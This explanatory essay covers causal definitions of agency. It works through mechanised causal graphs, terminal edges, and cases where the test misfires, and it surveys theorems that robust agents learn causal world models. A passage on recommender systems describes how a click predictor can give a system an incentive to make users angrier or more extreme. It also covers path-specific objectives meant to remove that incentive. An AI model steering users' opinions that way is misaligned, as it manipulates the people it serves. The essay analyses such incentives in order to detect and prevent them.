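The last step needs no further experiments. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its rule, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its rule. Every other variable is a chance variable. Two variables belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects their rules, whichever way the edges point. The experimenter then removes the rules and keeps the ordinary arrows, which leaves a game graph.

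In the mouse example, the only terminal edge runs from *Ũ* to *D̃*, so the mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and both belong to one agent. The mouse's position is a chance variable.

When there is more than one decision, the terminal edges show which decisions belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues adapt an example from Langlois and Everitt in which a learning program chooses two actions in turn and a human can override either one. At each stage, the action the program chooses and the action that occurs are separate variables. Terminal edges run from the rule for the final utility to both of the program's decision rules, so the procedure assigns both decisions to the same agent.

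Ordinary, non-terminal arrows also run from the rules for overriding to the program's decision rules. They mean that the best way to act depends on how the human tends to override, even if the program can't observe whether a particular action will go through. Langlois and Everitt had drawn the program's policy as an ordinary decision with an arrow into it from the human's modification, which could suggest that the program observes the override before acting. Drawing the rules separately avoids this confusion.

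Kenton and colleagues also try the procedure on a chain with no agent, *X* → *Y* → *Z*. The lawn with a timer is a chain of this kind. The timer, the soil and the grass each have a rule, so the experimenter tests six possible arrows between rules. Changing any one rule leaves the other two unchanged, so none of the six arrows exists, and there are no terminal edges, decisions or utilities. The procedure returns the graph it started with, as it would for the rock in the pipe and the clockwork mouse.

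### Five assumptions

The procedure will find a decision under fairly weak conditions. The graph must include the agent's utility or a variable on the way to it, and this variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these conditions alone, however, the procedure may also label some variables as decisions when they are not.

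A guarantee against errors of both kinds requires much more. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, describe the requirement as agents being ideal game-theoretic players. The paper's five assumptions spell this out:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, and paths from its decisions to its utilities connect all of them into one group. No two agents share a utility.
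2. Whatever rules the experimenter changes, every agent does as well as it can on average, given the other agents' rules, in every situation in which it might have to decide.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order. If several rules are equally good, an agent always picks the one that comes first in its order.
4. Only decisions have rules with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can give a variable any rule that determines its value from its direct causes without chance. If the variable has no causes, the experimenter can set it to any constant.

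In the first assumption, a path from a decision to a utility counts only if it doesn't pass through another of the same agent's utilities.

The second assumption covers both what agents know and how well they choose, because an agent can't respond optimally to a change it hasn't noticed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a closely related idea. It defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, which gives the policy the agent would follow after each change to the environment. An agent is "robustly capable" if that policy is the best one for every change. The mouse's map sends *q* = 0.9 to "right" and *q* = 0.1 to "left". The clockwork mouse would also count as an agent, though not a robustly capable one, because the definition allows a map that gives the same policy every time. The paper applies the definition to trained AI systems and doesn't need it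 to distinguish them from non-agents such as rocks.

The cuts depend on the fixed order in the third assumption. When the experimenter carries the mouse to the right-hand square, going left and going right become equally good. A mouse that broke ties arbitrarily might go right while *q* was 0.9 and left after *q* changed to 0.1. The mouse would appear to respond to the change when it had no reason to, and the arrow from the cheese would fail the second condition.

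### Why the procedure works

Kenton and colleagues prove that if a system is a game that meets all five assumptions, the procedure recovers its game graph exactly, including the arrows, the decisions, the utilities and the assignment of variables to agents.

For the ordinary arrows, the only complication is that an agent may ignore something it can observe. The experimenter therefore temporarily replaces the agent's decision rule with one that uses every observation, which the fifth assumption allows.

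To see why the procedure finds every decision, take a decision with two options, 0 and 1, and a utility that it leads to. The first assumption ensures that there is such a utility. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The experimenter makes each variable on the path copy the one before it, and makes every other variable ignore the decision. The utility is now 1 if the agent chooses 1, and 0 if it chooses 0.
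2. The agent chooses 1, by the second assumption.
3. The experimenter inverts the utility's rule, so that only choosing 0 gives a utility of 1. The agent switches to 0.
4. This response persists after the experimenter cuts the utility off from anything it affects, so the arrow from the utility's rule to the decision rule meets the first condition.
5. If the experimenter instead cuts the decision off from its effects, every decision rule has the same expected utility. The agent keeps to the first rule in its order, so the arrow meets the second condition as well.

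For the mouse, this means removing the ice, then moving the cheese from one side, where it was certain to be, to the other.

A variable that isn't a utility can't have an outgoing terminal edge. If the experimenter holds all the other rules fixed, changing this variable's rule can affect the agent's utility only through the variable itself. But the first condition involves cutting the variable off from everything it affects, so the change makes no difference to what the agent can achieve, and the agent has no reason to respond.

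The proof must also show that the procedure never labels a non-decision as a decision. This part relies directly on the fourth assumption, that only decisions have incoming terminal edges, so it is much weaker than the other half of the result. If a natural process had an incoming terminal edge, the procedure would label it as a decision, and the theorem would not rule out this error because its assumptions would not hold.

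Finally, the terminal edges correspond to the paths from decisions to utilities but run in the opposite direction. Under the first assumption, each connected group of these paths belongs to a single agent, so each connected group of terminal edges does too.

The theorem assumes that the system consists of agents with decisions and utilities, and shows that the right experiments reveal which variables are decisions and which are utilities. It can't show that everything with an incoming terminal edge should be called an agent, because that depends on whether one accepts the definition.

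The 2022 procedure also assumes that the experimenter knows which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues, who also object to its yes-or-no answer, give the example of a mouse that sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it. They argue that the causal structure is the same as in the earlier mouse example, but the procedure finds no agent because no variable is labelled a "mechanism". The answer therefore depends, they argue, on a label that the 2022 paper never defines. The derivation from two cycles can supply the labels when a situation repeats, although the modeller still decides which earlier variables to remove.

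They also consider the procedure too theoretical to use in practice. One reader of the forum post by Kenton and colleagues similarly felt that the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than it showed how to do it. When asked how much computation the procedure would take, Everitt replied that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. Everitt sees the main benefit as knowing what experiment one *could* run, because this forces people who argue about agents to state their assumptions. The mouse example supports this view, since one can identify the mouse's goal by working out what it would do after each cut, without building the grid.

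### Translating a game graph back

Sometimes a modeller already has a game graph, perhaps because an engineer has labelled the decisions and utilities in a computer program. Kenton and colleagues give another algorithm that finds the arrows between rules that the graph implies. It gives each variable a rule, then considers each decision *D* with each other variable *V*. As in Koller and Milch's test, it adds a dummy parent to *V* that stands for possible changes to the rule for *V*. If the graph allows this dummy to carry information about the agent's utilities downstream of *D*, even when *D* and everything the agent observed before choosing are known, the algorithm draws an arrow from *Ṽ* to *D̃*. The arrow is terminal if *V* is one of the agent's utilities and a path from *D* reaches *V* without passing through another of them.

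For the mouse, this recovers both arrows into *D̃* and marks only the one from the cheese as terminal. If the floor is icy only on cold days, and the mouse can feel the cold before it chooses, the algorithm draws no arrow from the rule for the weather to the mouse's rule. The mouse needs to know how to behave on cold and warm days, but not how often cold days come.

That last result assumes that agents choose well in every situation, including those that never arise. Hammond and colleagues show that a weaker standard of rationality can add arrows. Suppose the mouse only has to do as well as possible on average. Any behaviour on cold days is then acceptable in a place where it is never cold, but only good behaviour is acceptable once some days are cold. The weather therefore affects which rules the mouse may choose, so the graph needs an arrow for it.

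Under the five assumptions, translating a game graph into a mechanised graph and back always returns the original, but starting from a mechanised graph, the round trip may lose arrows. A game graph has no rules, and the algorithm that restores them draws arrows only into the rules of decisions, so any arrow into another variable's rule disappears. To prevent this, Kenton and colleagues add the condition that every rule with an incoming arrow must also have an incoming terminal edge.

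A missing arrow can change the conclusion about what an agent is trying to influence. Systems that recommend content may push users towards extreme opinions, because the clicks of people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and co-authors proposed to prevent this by rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In their game graph, no path leads from the user's later opinions to the system's utility, so they concluded that the system would have no incentive to control how the user's opinions changed.

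But suppose engineers had built the click predictor from data on past users. If people started to react differently to recommended content, the data would change, which would change the predictor and, in turn, which recommendations scored best. In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the rule for the user's later opinions to the rule for predicted clicks, and another runs from the rule for predicted clicks to the system's decision rule. The first arrow isn't terminal, because the second condition requires the rule for predicted clicks to stop responding when the effects of predicted clicks are cut. Predicted clicks affect nothing else in the graph, so there is nothing to cut and the rule still responds. Since predicted clicks are not a decision, the game graph leaves the first arrow out.

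Kenton and colleagues think such a system could be influencing its users in a goal-directed way, because it adapts to changes in how its recommendations affect them. They add that Everitt and co-authors probably had in mind a predictor built differently, for which the original conclusion might hold. The two predictors have the same game graph, so nobody could tell from the graph which one was safe. Kenton and colleagues therefore recommend using a game graph to infer an agent's incentives only if no arrows enter the rules of non-decision variables.

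## When the test gives the wrong answer

The theorem guarantees a correct answer only if all five assumptions hold, and few real systems meet them all. When an assumption fails, the procedure may miss an agent or label something as a decision that hardly anyone would call one.

### An agent that disappears

Suppose a neighbour's tree shades Mr Jones's lawn. Mr Jones decides whether to leave a ladder by the fence, *L*. The neighbour decides whether to take a day off to prune the tree, *P*, and has to arrange this before seeing whether the ladder is there. Pruning is worth 2 to the neighbour with the ladder and −1 without it, and not pruning is worth 0. Mr Jones gains 1 if the neighbour prunes, and leaving the ladder out costs him nothing. With *J* for Mr Jones's utility and *N* for the neighbour's, the arrows are:

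```
Rules:      L̃ -----> P̃ <--terminal-- Ñ        J̃

Variables:  L -----> N <------------ P -----> J
```

No path leads from *L* to *J*, which violates the first assumption. Kenton and colleagues discuss a game of this form and show that the procedure fails to identify one of the two players.

To test for an arrow from *J̃* to *L̃*, the experimenter holds the neighbour's rule fixed. Whether the neighbour prunes then doesn't depend on what Mr Jones does with the ladder. Even if Mr Jones came to prefer shade, moving the ladder wouldn't get him any, so his rule would stay the same. The neighbour's rule does change with the value of pruning and with Mr Jones's habits.

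| Variable | What it is | Label from the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | Mr Jones's decision | Chance |
| *J* | Mr Jones's utility | Chance |
| *P* | The neighbour's decision | Decision |
| *N* | The neighbour's utility | Utility |

If pruning made no difference to the neighbour, each person would affect only the other's utility. There would then be no arrows between rules, and the test would identify neither agent.

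The real Mr Jones would probably leave the ladder out, because a neighbour who can count on finding it there will prune. His rule for the ladder affects his utility through the path *L̃* → *P̃* → *P* → *J*, although his action on any one day does not. Kenton and colleagues note that their second and third assumptions exclude agents who reason along such a path. They leave open which agents learn to use it.

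Unrolling the graph week by week can let the test identify Mr Jones as an agent again. If the neighbour judges Mr Jones's habits by whether the ladder was out last week, an arrow runs from last week's ladder to this week's pruning, so a path runs from Mr Jones's decision to his utility. The experimenter can now hold the neighbour's rule fixed at "prune if the ladder was out last week" and see Mr Jones respond to a change in what he wants. Unrolling doesn't help if the two meet only once and the neighbour predicts what Mr Jones will do from his character, because there is no earlier week to add to the graph.

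### Agents that respond too little

The second assumption requires agents to choose as well as possible in every situation. Suppose instead that the mouse on the ice habitually goes right, and switches only if that would raise its chance of cheese by more than 0.5. On the original ice, where it ends up on the chosen side 75% of the time, switching to the left gains at most 0.5, even if the cheese is certain to be on the left. The mouse never switches, so the experimenter finds no arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule. If the experimenter uses a dry floor and puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, switching gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the mouse goes left. An experimenter who suspects that an agent responds only to large gains should therefore try extreme changes and remove whatever weakens the link between the action and the outcome.

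The modeller can also build the sluggishness into the model. In Hammond and colleagues' framework, an agent's list of acceptable rules can include every rule within some margin of the best. With a margin of 0.5, both "left" and "right" are always acceptable on the original ice, so the graph correctly has no arrow there. On the dry floor, the list changes when the cheese moves. But the modeller has to choose the margin, and Kenton and colleagues' theorem covers only agents with a margin of zero.

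Learning programs can fail to respond for other reasons. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes between an incentive that is present, meaning that some behaviour would improve performance, and one that a program pursues. A program may not pursue an incentive because it lacks the capacity to find the behaviour, has had too little training, or was unlucky. The paper's remedy is a set of "unit tests", environments so simple that a program should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

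Training can also hide an incentive. A content recommender could improve its predictions by driving away users who are hard to predict. If its training algorithm optimises only for immediate results, the recommender may never learn to do this. But engineers sometimes train many versions of a program at once and copy the most successful, and this outer process can favour versions that drive the difficult users away. An experimenter who watched one version briefly would find no response, but might find one by watching the whole process for longer. MacDermott and colleagues suggest testing changes on several timescales for this kind of reason. Responses to cold, for example, range from a person putting on a coat to a species growing warmer fur, which may take many generations.

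Sometimes the agent never learns about a change. Suppose a player tries each arm of a two-armed slot machine ten times and then sticks with the better one. If a technician later improves the abandoned arm, the player won't find out. The experimenter can solve this by making the change before the first pull. The problem is harder to solve when no trial could reveal the result. People who write wills care about what happens after their death, which they can't learn from experience. A lawyer can tell them that the law has changed, but no one can explain such a change to a mouse.

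For all these reasons, a response tells the experimenter more than the lack of one does.

### A recommender that learns from its users' reactions

The recommender that maximises *predicted* clicks has a different problem. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt and co-authors, proposed this design and contains the criterion used to conclude that it had no incentive to influence its users. Under that criterion, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable, meaning a reason to influence it as a means to something else, only if the graph contains a path from the decision through that variable to the utility. Replacing actual clicks with predicted ones removes the path through the user's later opinions.

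To see what the graph leaves out, suppose the system shows each user either two calm posts or two angry ones. Users at first click on 50% of calm posts and 40% of angry posts. Seeing an angry post makes them angrier, so they click on the next angry post 80% of the time. Calm posts have no such effect. The predictor could learn from complete past sessions, in which users clicked on 60% of angry posts, or from posts that users saw one at a time.

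| Data for the predictor | Predicted clicks, calm | Predicted clicks, angry | System shows | If angry posts left users unmoved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sessions | 50% | 60% | Angry posts | Predicts 40% for angry posts, shows calm ones |
| Posts shown singly | 50% | 40% | Calm posts | Same predictions, shows calm posts |

With the first predictor, the system shows angry posts *because* they make users angrier, and it would stop if they didn't. With the second, its choice doesn't depend on this effect. The two systems have the same game graph, and only the arrows between rules distinguish them.

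*Agent Incentives* warned that the predictor must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, and suggested training it to predict clicks on posts offered individually. Its conclusion was therefore correct for the second predictor. But the graph couldn't show this condition, so someone who copied the graph could easily miss it. The extra arrow from the users' rule to the predictor's rule changes what we should think the recommender is trying to do, although it doesn't make the predictor an agent.

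Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a more general remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call something, such as a person's political opinions, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately changing it could easily do harm. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under a default action. If the default is to show calm posts, angry posts score 40% no matter how much they would anger users, so the system shows calm ones.

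This removes the incentive to change users' opinions, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system may still change them as a side effect. The method is safe only if influence that isn't aimed at opinions is unlikely to harm them, and the researchers consider it an open problem to prove this about any real system. The method also needs a good model of the users, because experiments alone can't determine the scores beyond a single time step.

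### Does repeating what paid make an agent?

Now consider the player who starts with a random arm, repeats it if it paid and otherwise switches. The payoff affects nothing else in the graph, so the arrow from the payoff rule to the player's rule meets the first condition for a terminal edge. For the second condition, the experimenter makes the payoff ignore the arm, so that both arms pay with the same probability *r*. The player pulls the first arm on the second pull after either a win on the first arm or a loss on the second, which has probability

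0.5 × *r* + 0.5 × (1 − *r*) = 0.5.

The player's rule stops responding to the payoff rate once the choice of arm has no effect on payoffs. The arrow from the payoff rate to the rule is therefore terminal, so the procedure labels the arm as a decision and the payoff as a utility. Kenton and colleagues get the same labels for a bandit algorithm that learns from its previous pull.

The result depends on how the player chooses the first arm to pull. A player who always starts with the first arm pulls it again with probability *r*, so this player's second pull responds to the payoff rate. The difference between 0.5 and the probability of pulling the first arm is then multiplied by |2*r* − 1| with each pull. If *r* is 0.8, the difference is 0.3 on the second pull and less than 0.01 by the ninth. But if both arms always pay, the player never leaves the first arm. Applied strictly, the second condition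 therefore excludes this player but includes one who starts at random, although both follow the same rule after the first pull.

The procedure also doesn't show whether the player wants payoffs. A player who switches after a win and repeats after a loss would also pass, since the chance of pulling the first arm is again 0.5 whenever the payoff doesn't depend on the arm. With payoff rates of 0.8 and 0.3, this player pulls the better arm only 25% of the time on the second pull. This player could be described as an agent that tries to avoid payoffs, but the procedure uses the label "utility" in both cases.

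A more serious difficulty is that a pebble can follow the original rule. Suppose a pebble lies in one of two hollows in a stream bed and is equally likely to start in either. If the water around it is rough that day, the current knocks it into the other hollow; otherwise it stays. The first hollow is calm on 80% of days and the second on 30%. The pebble is then in the first hollow on the second day with probability 0.75, or 0.25 if someone swaps the two currents. The probability is 0.5 whenever both hollows are calm equally often. These numbers all match the player's, so the procedure labels the pebble's position as a decision and calm water as its utility. The pebble also passes the second condition, which ice in a crevice failed. The theorem's fourth assumption simply excludes such cases.

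One response is to require that an agent also represent how actions relate to outcomes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* does this by adding an outcome model to Kenton and colleagues' informal definition. The player keeps track only of the last arm and whether it paid, so this requirement would exclude the player as well as the pebble. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) similarly argues that people's sense of agency seems to depend on representing alternatives and comparing their outcomes, not merely on following condition–action rules.

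The same paper cites a 2024 proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. This suggests the player manages without a model because the test was easy. If the machine shows the result of each pull one pull late, the player credits each payoff to the wrong pull and, in the long run, chooses the better arm only 54% of the time, compared with 78% without the delay. A player who understood the delay could easily allow for it.

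MacDermott and colleagues would instead treat the rule as having a small degree of agency. They use Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt through evolution, experience, planning and learning from others, and they propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change. The player adapts through experience, quickly but not very well. When one arm pays out 20% of the time and the other 10%, the player chooses the better arm on only 53% of pulls.

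Treating agency as a matter of degree seems better than excluding the player, because the labels predict what happens when someone changes the machine. But the pebble adapts exactly as quickly and as well, so anyone who counts the player as an agent for this reason has to count the pebble too. Separating them would require looking at something other than how the choice responds to its effects, such as what happens inside the player or how the player came to follow the rule.

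### Who sorts the variables?

Ryan Carey, commenting on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, doubted that physical systems come already sorted into variables and rules. Carey argued that to apply the definition to a physical system, someone would have to know what counts as a policy and which of the policy's causes count as representations of the action's effects, because the effects themselves can't cause the action. For example, how accurate must an ant's belief about a coming battle be before it counts as a reason to fight? Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

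Everitt replied that the two-cycle derivation sorts the variables of a repeated game. This reply also answers part of the question about representations. In the derivation, earlier pulls and payoffs cause the player's rule, and we don't need to decide whether the player has beliefs about them.

The reply doesn't cover the tenant who waters Mr Jones's lawn once after reading a note. There is no earlier cycle to average over, and the tenant responds to a change in the grass only if the note is accurate. The modeller has to decide that the note represents the effects of watering, which is the kind of judgement Carey had in mind. Even for a repeated game, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the conclusion depends entirely on the modeller's choice of variables.

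The recommender shows that even engineers who know how a system works can struggle to tell ordinary variables from mechanisms. Its game graph includes the system's model of the user as an ordinary variable. Commenting on the post by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov argued that this model is a mechanism, because it describes how the user's preferences work, and that it appears among the ordinary variables only because other variables depend on it. Leventov redrew the graph accordingly and got different arrows between the rules. In that version, whether the rule for predicted clicks depends on users' reactions is a separate choice, since engineers could learn the user model from data but calculate clicks from it with a fixed formula.

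Everitt also defended the work as conceptual and said it was "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms exist. This is a more modest claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which describes an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. Still, the recommender example supports Everitt's view, since nobody had to run an experiment to find the problem.

The conceptual defence answers complaints about how hard the experiments are to run, but it doesn't answer Carey's objection, because a thought experiment needs sorted variables as much as a laboratory experiment does. For a learning program, the engineers can usually sort them, since they know which code runs in each round and which process changes that code between rounds. For an animal in a repeated task, the experimenter often can too. The objection remains strongest for a physical system that nobody designed and that acts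 only once, where the definition gives no answer until someone has decided what the system's policy is.

### Does the theorem find agents or presuppose them?

The theorem starts from a game that already has agents in it, and guarantees that the test will find all of them when nothing else triggers the test. In other systems, the test may also identify things that aren't agents.

Kenton and colleagues also prove that their first algorithm recovers the correct arrows, including the terminal ones, for any system with a mechanised structural causal model, as long as the experimenter can make the necessary cuts. The system does not need to contain an agent, and nothing in it has to behave optimally. The algorithm can therefore discover that one variable's rule responds to another's only because of what the first variable brings about. The pebble example is a reason to hesitate before calling every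 such response a decision.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* criticises definitions that need an outside agent to separate a system from its surroundings, because that agent would need another to separate it from its own surroundings, and so on without end. It counts the work of Kenton and colleagues among approaches that model agents from outside. The regress would be a serious problem for a theory of how agents come to exist, but it matters less for a test, because needing someone to carry out the test doesn't imply that the system under test depends on that person.

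An experimenter can check some of the theorem's assumptions afterwards. Once the procedure has labelled the mouse's choice and the cheese, the experimenter can use the labels to predict which way the mouse will go under new combinations of ice and cheese, then test those predictions. If the mouse often chooses the worse side, the assumption that it chooses optimally was wrong. The repeat-if-paid player and the pebble would both fail this check, because an optimal player would settle on the better arm. The experimenter therefore can't use the check to determine which of the two is making a decision.

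## Deciding whether the agent is the part or the process that made it

The player and the pebble respond to their surroundings in the same way, but someone may have taught the player the rule because it tends to give good results. A thermostat's rule also comes from someone else. Suppose an installer connects the earlier thermostat, which switches on below 20 degrees, to a reversed heater that cools the room by 2 degrees per cycle when it is on. The room also loses 1 degree per cycle on its own. Starting at 17 degrees, the thermostat keeps the heater on, and the temperature falls to 14, 11 and 8. With the heater off, it would have fallen only to 16, 15 and 14.

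Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat connected to a heater that works in reverse. The existing thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat, perhaps one that switches on *above* 20 degrees. They conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

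A slightly more complicated device could manage without the designers. Suppose a controller runs the heater for one cycle, leaves it off for the next, and records how much the temperature changed each time. From then on, it chooses whichever setting should bring the room closer to 20 degrees, and chooses "off" if there is no difference. Both devices start at 17 degrees:

| Device and heater | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 5 |
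|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, ordinary heater | 18 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Thermostat, reversed heater | 14 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Controller, ordinary heater | 18 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Controller, reversed heater | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The controller can't warm a room that has no working heater, but it stops making the room colder. It also meets the condition that the thermostat failed earlier. If someone disconnects the heater, the room changes by the same amount whether the switch is on or off, so the controller settles on "off" however fast the room is cooling. (This assumes that the weather is steady during the two trial cycles. A cold draught in one of them would mislead it.)

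### Before or after the design

If someone reverses the heater before the designers start work, the designers give the thermostat a different rule, so a mechanised graph has an arrow from the rule for the heater's effect to the rule for the switch. If someone reverses the heater after the thermostat has left the factory, the thermostat keeps the same rule and the graph has no such arrow.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The trained program, called a policy, usually stops changing when training ends, so it would behave differently only if someone retrained it in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy. Similarly, a mouse that learned to run right for cheese and then lost the ability to learn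 would behave just like the clockwork mouse.

Kenton and colleagues think it is an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They accept that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient.

Including the process can also change the goal. The thermostat keeps the room near 20 degrees, but its designers may only want to sell thermostats. If customers began to prefer cold bedrooms, the firm would make thermostats that keep rooms near 16. The test for terminal edges would identify sales as the utility, because the designers would stop caring about the temperature if it no longer affected sales.

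The process has no obvious starting point either. Designers made the thermostat, teachers trained the designers, and evolution produced both the teachers and the designers. One way to decide how far back to go is to ask when the change happens. If someone reverses the heater's effect after the designers have left school but before they start work, the change affects how they design the thermostat but not how they were taught.

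### Proper agents

Ryan Carey asked several questions about how to sort variables in a physical system, including whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. On this view, it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. Everitt gave the same answer about an ant's decision to fight.

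Evolution can pass the causal test. Thick fur spreads in a cold climate because it keeps animals warm, and if it stopped doing that, natural selection would no longer favour it. But the comparison with the thermostat is imperfect, because everyone already agrees that the thermostat's designers are agents, so it is natural to say that the thermostat got its purpose from them. Few people would call evolution an agent before accepting the causal definition, so the reflex gives them no independent reason to accept it.

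One critic objected that most readers think of agents as physical things, and that a thermostat and the history of its design form a single thing only for someone who treats a process as an object extended through time. The critic also objected to asking whether a learned policy is an agent, because a policy is either an abstract description of behaviour or a record of that description on a device. In the critic's view, it would be clearer to ask whether the physical object that follows the policy is an agent.

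The first objection matters in practice. Someone in a freezing room can unplug the thermostat but can't change the process that designed it, which may have ended years ago. If the firm has closed, nothing that still exists will respond to the reversed heater. If the firm monitors its thermostats and sends them new software every month, the firm and the thermostat together will correct the problem within weeks. Both firms would have designed a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat with its creation process is an agent in both cases, but the person in the cold room needs to know which case it is.

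Everitt has suggested a narrower category that fits this concern better: "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. People qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, while an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. Everitt called these thoughts half-developed, but they suggest a simple test, which is to change the world *after* the process that made the agent has ended.

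| Candidate | What made it | If the world had been different beforehand | If the world changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Designers | They would have built a different thermostat | No response |
| Policy with no memory | Training | Training would have produced a different policy | No response |
| Spinal reflex | Evolution | A different reflex would have evolved | No response |
| Person | Evolution and upbringing | A different person would have grown up | The person acts differently |

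### What the part has to remember

To adapt by itself, a part must contain something that differs between the old world and the new one. Suppose the heaters are unreliable. When an ordinary heater is on, the room warms by 1 degree in 90% of cycles and cools by 3 degrees in the other 10%. With a reversed heater, the room warms in 10% of cycles and cools in 90%. If the room is at 17 degrees, a device that responds only to the current temperature will do the same thing with both heaters, so its action will be wrong for one of them.

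*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how much this reduces an agent's success. The agent bets on what its actions will lead to, such as whether switching the heater on will warm the room. If it knew which heater it had, it would win 90% of its bets. If its memory is the same in both rooms, it has to bet the same way in both, so it wins 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. With each room equally likely, it wins half its bets overall, and choosing at random doesn't improve this. It therefore loses 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%, of the success it could have had.

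Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an outcome has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both loses, on average, at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ) of the achievable success on bets about that outcome. In the heater example, γ is 0.4. An agent that does nearly as well as possible must therefore have a memory that differs between such histories. Nayebi compares these lasting internal variables to emotions, which also influence behaviour across many tasks, but makes no claim about feelings.

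The controller meets this requirement by recording two temperature changes, though one bit, for "ordinary" or "reversed", is enough to distinguish two heaters. The result applies only to differences that the bets test. An agent that never has to bet on humidity doesn't need to remember how the heater affects humidity.

### Recovering a model of the world from choices

One bit would not be enough for an agent that had to cope with every possible change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that such an agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment. They start from the same idea of agency as Kenton and colleagues, but require the agent to adapt *well*. Their main assumptions are:

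- **The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment.** It affects the utility directly, as a bet on the weather affects the bettor's winnings but not the weather.
- **The environment matters.** No single decision is best in every possible state of the environment.
- **The agent copes with a very wide range of changes.** Each change replaces some values of a variable with others, such as "dry" with "wet", and a lottery may decide which change happens. The agent learns which change or lottery is in force but gets no chance to practise.

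Under these assumptions, someone who knows the utility function can work out the causal graph and probabilities of everything that affects the utility, just by seeing which policy the agent chooses after each change. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, meaning all except some whose probabilities balance exactly.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn will be green, and wins 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An experimenter wants to use these bets to find *p*, the chance that the grass is green after rain:

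1. The experimenter announces a lottery. With probability *q* there will be artificial rain, and otherwise someone will paint the grass brown.
2. The grass will therefore be green with probability *qp*.
3. The agent bets on brown when *q* is small. As the experimenter raises *q*, the agent switches to green when *qp* reaches one half.
4. If the agent switches at *q* = 0.625, then *p* = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.
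5. The experimenter repeats this with a drought instead of rain, using green paint if the agent would bet on brown in a drought. If the chance of green grass turns out to be different, rain affects the grass.

The experimenter can then work back to the causes of rain, one unknown probability at a time. The estimates are less precise if the agent is imperfect. An agent whose expected loss can be as high as 0.05 might switch anywhere between *q* = 0.59 and *q* = 0.66, which would put *p* between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that for small losses, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the loss.

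Real agents usually have to discover changes for themselves. Richens and Everitt reply that this is harder than being told about them. An agent that can discover changes could ignore the announcement, so the theorem covers it too.

The assumption about the agent's decision is a bigger problem for the heater, because reversing the heater changes what an action does to the room. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proof, and expected that they could drop it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version for agents whose actions do affect their environment. But the algorithm in their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), requires the direct effects of the agent's action as an input. In one of its examples, a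 program controls a sprinkler and has access to the current month. The algorithm is given how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass, and learns how likely rain is in each month. For the heater, it would have to be given how the heater's action affects the room, which is what the installer changed.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the problem through goals. Their agent can affect its environment and always sees the environment's complete state. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the effects of actions never change. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

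If *P* is the probability that a particular action in one state leads to another, the agent's policy reveals *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The ordinary heater has a 90% chance of warming the room. The error in estimating that chance is at most 0.14 when *n* is 11 and δ is 0.1, and at most 0.045 when *n* is 101 and δ is the same. If the agent has half the best possible chance of success at these longer goals, the limit rises only to 0.06, so even an agent that often fails at long tasks must have learned a lot about its environment.

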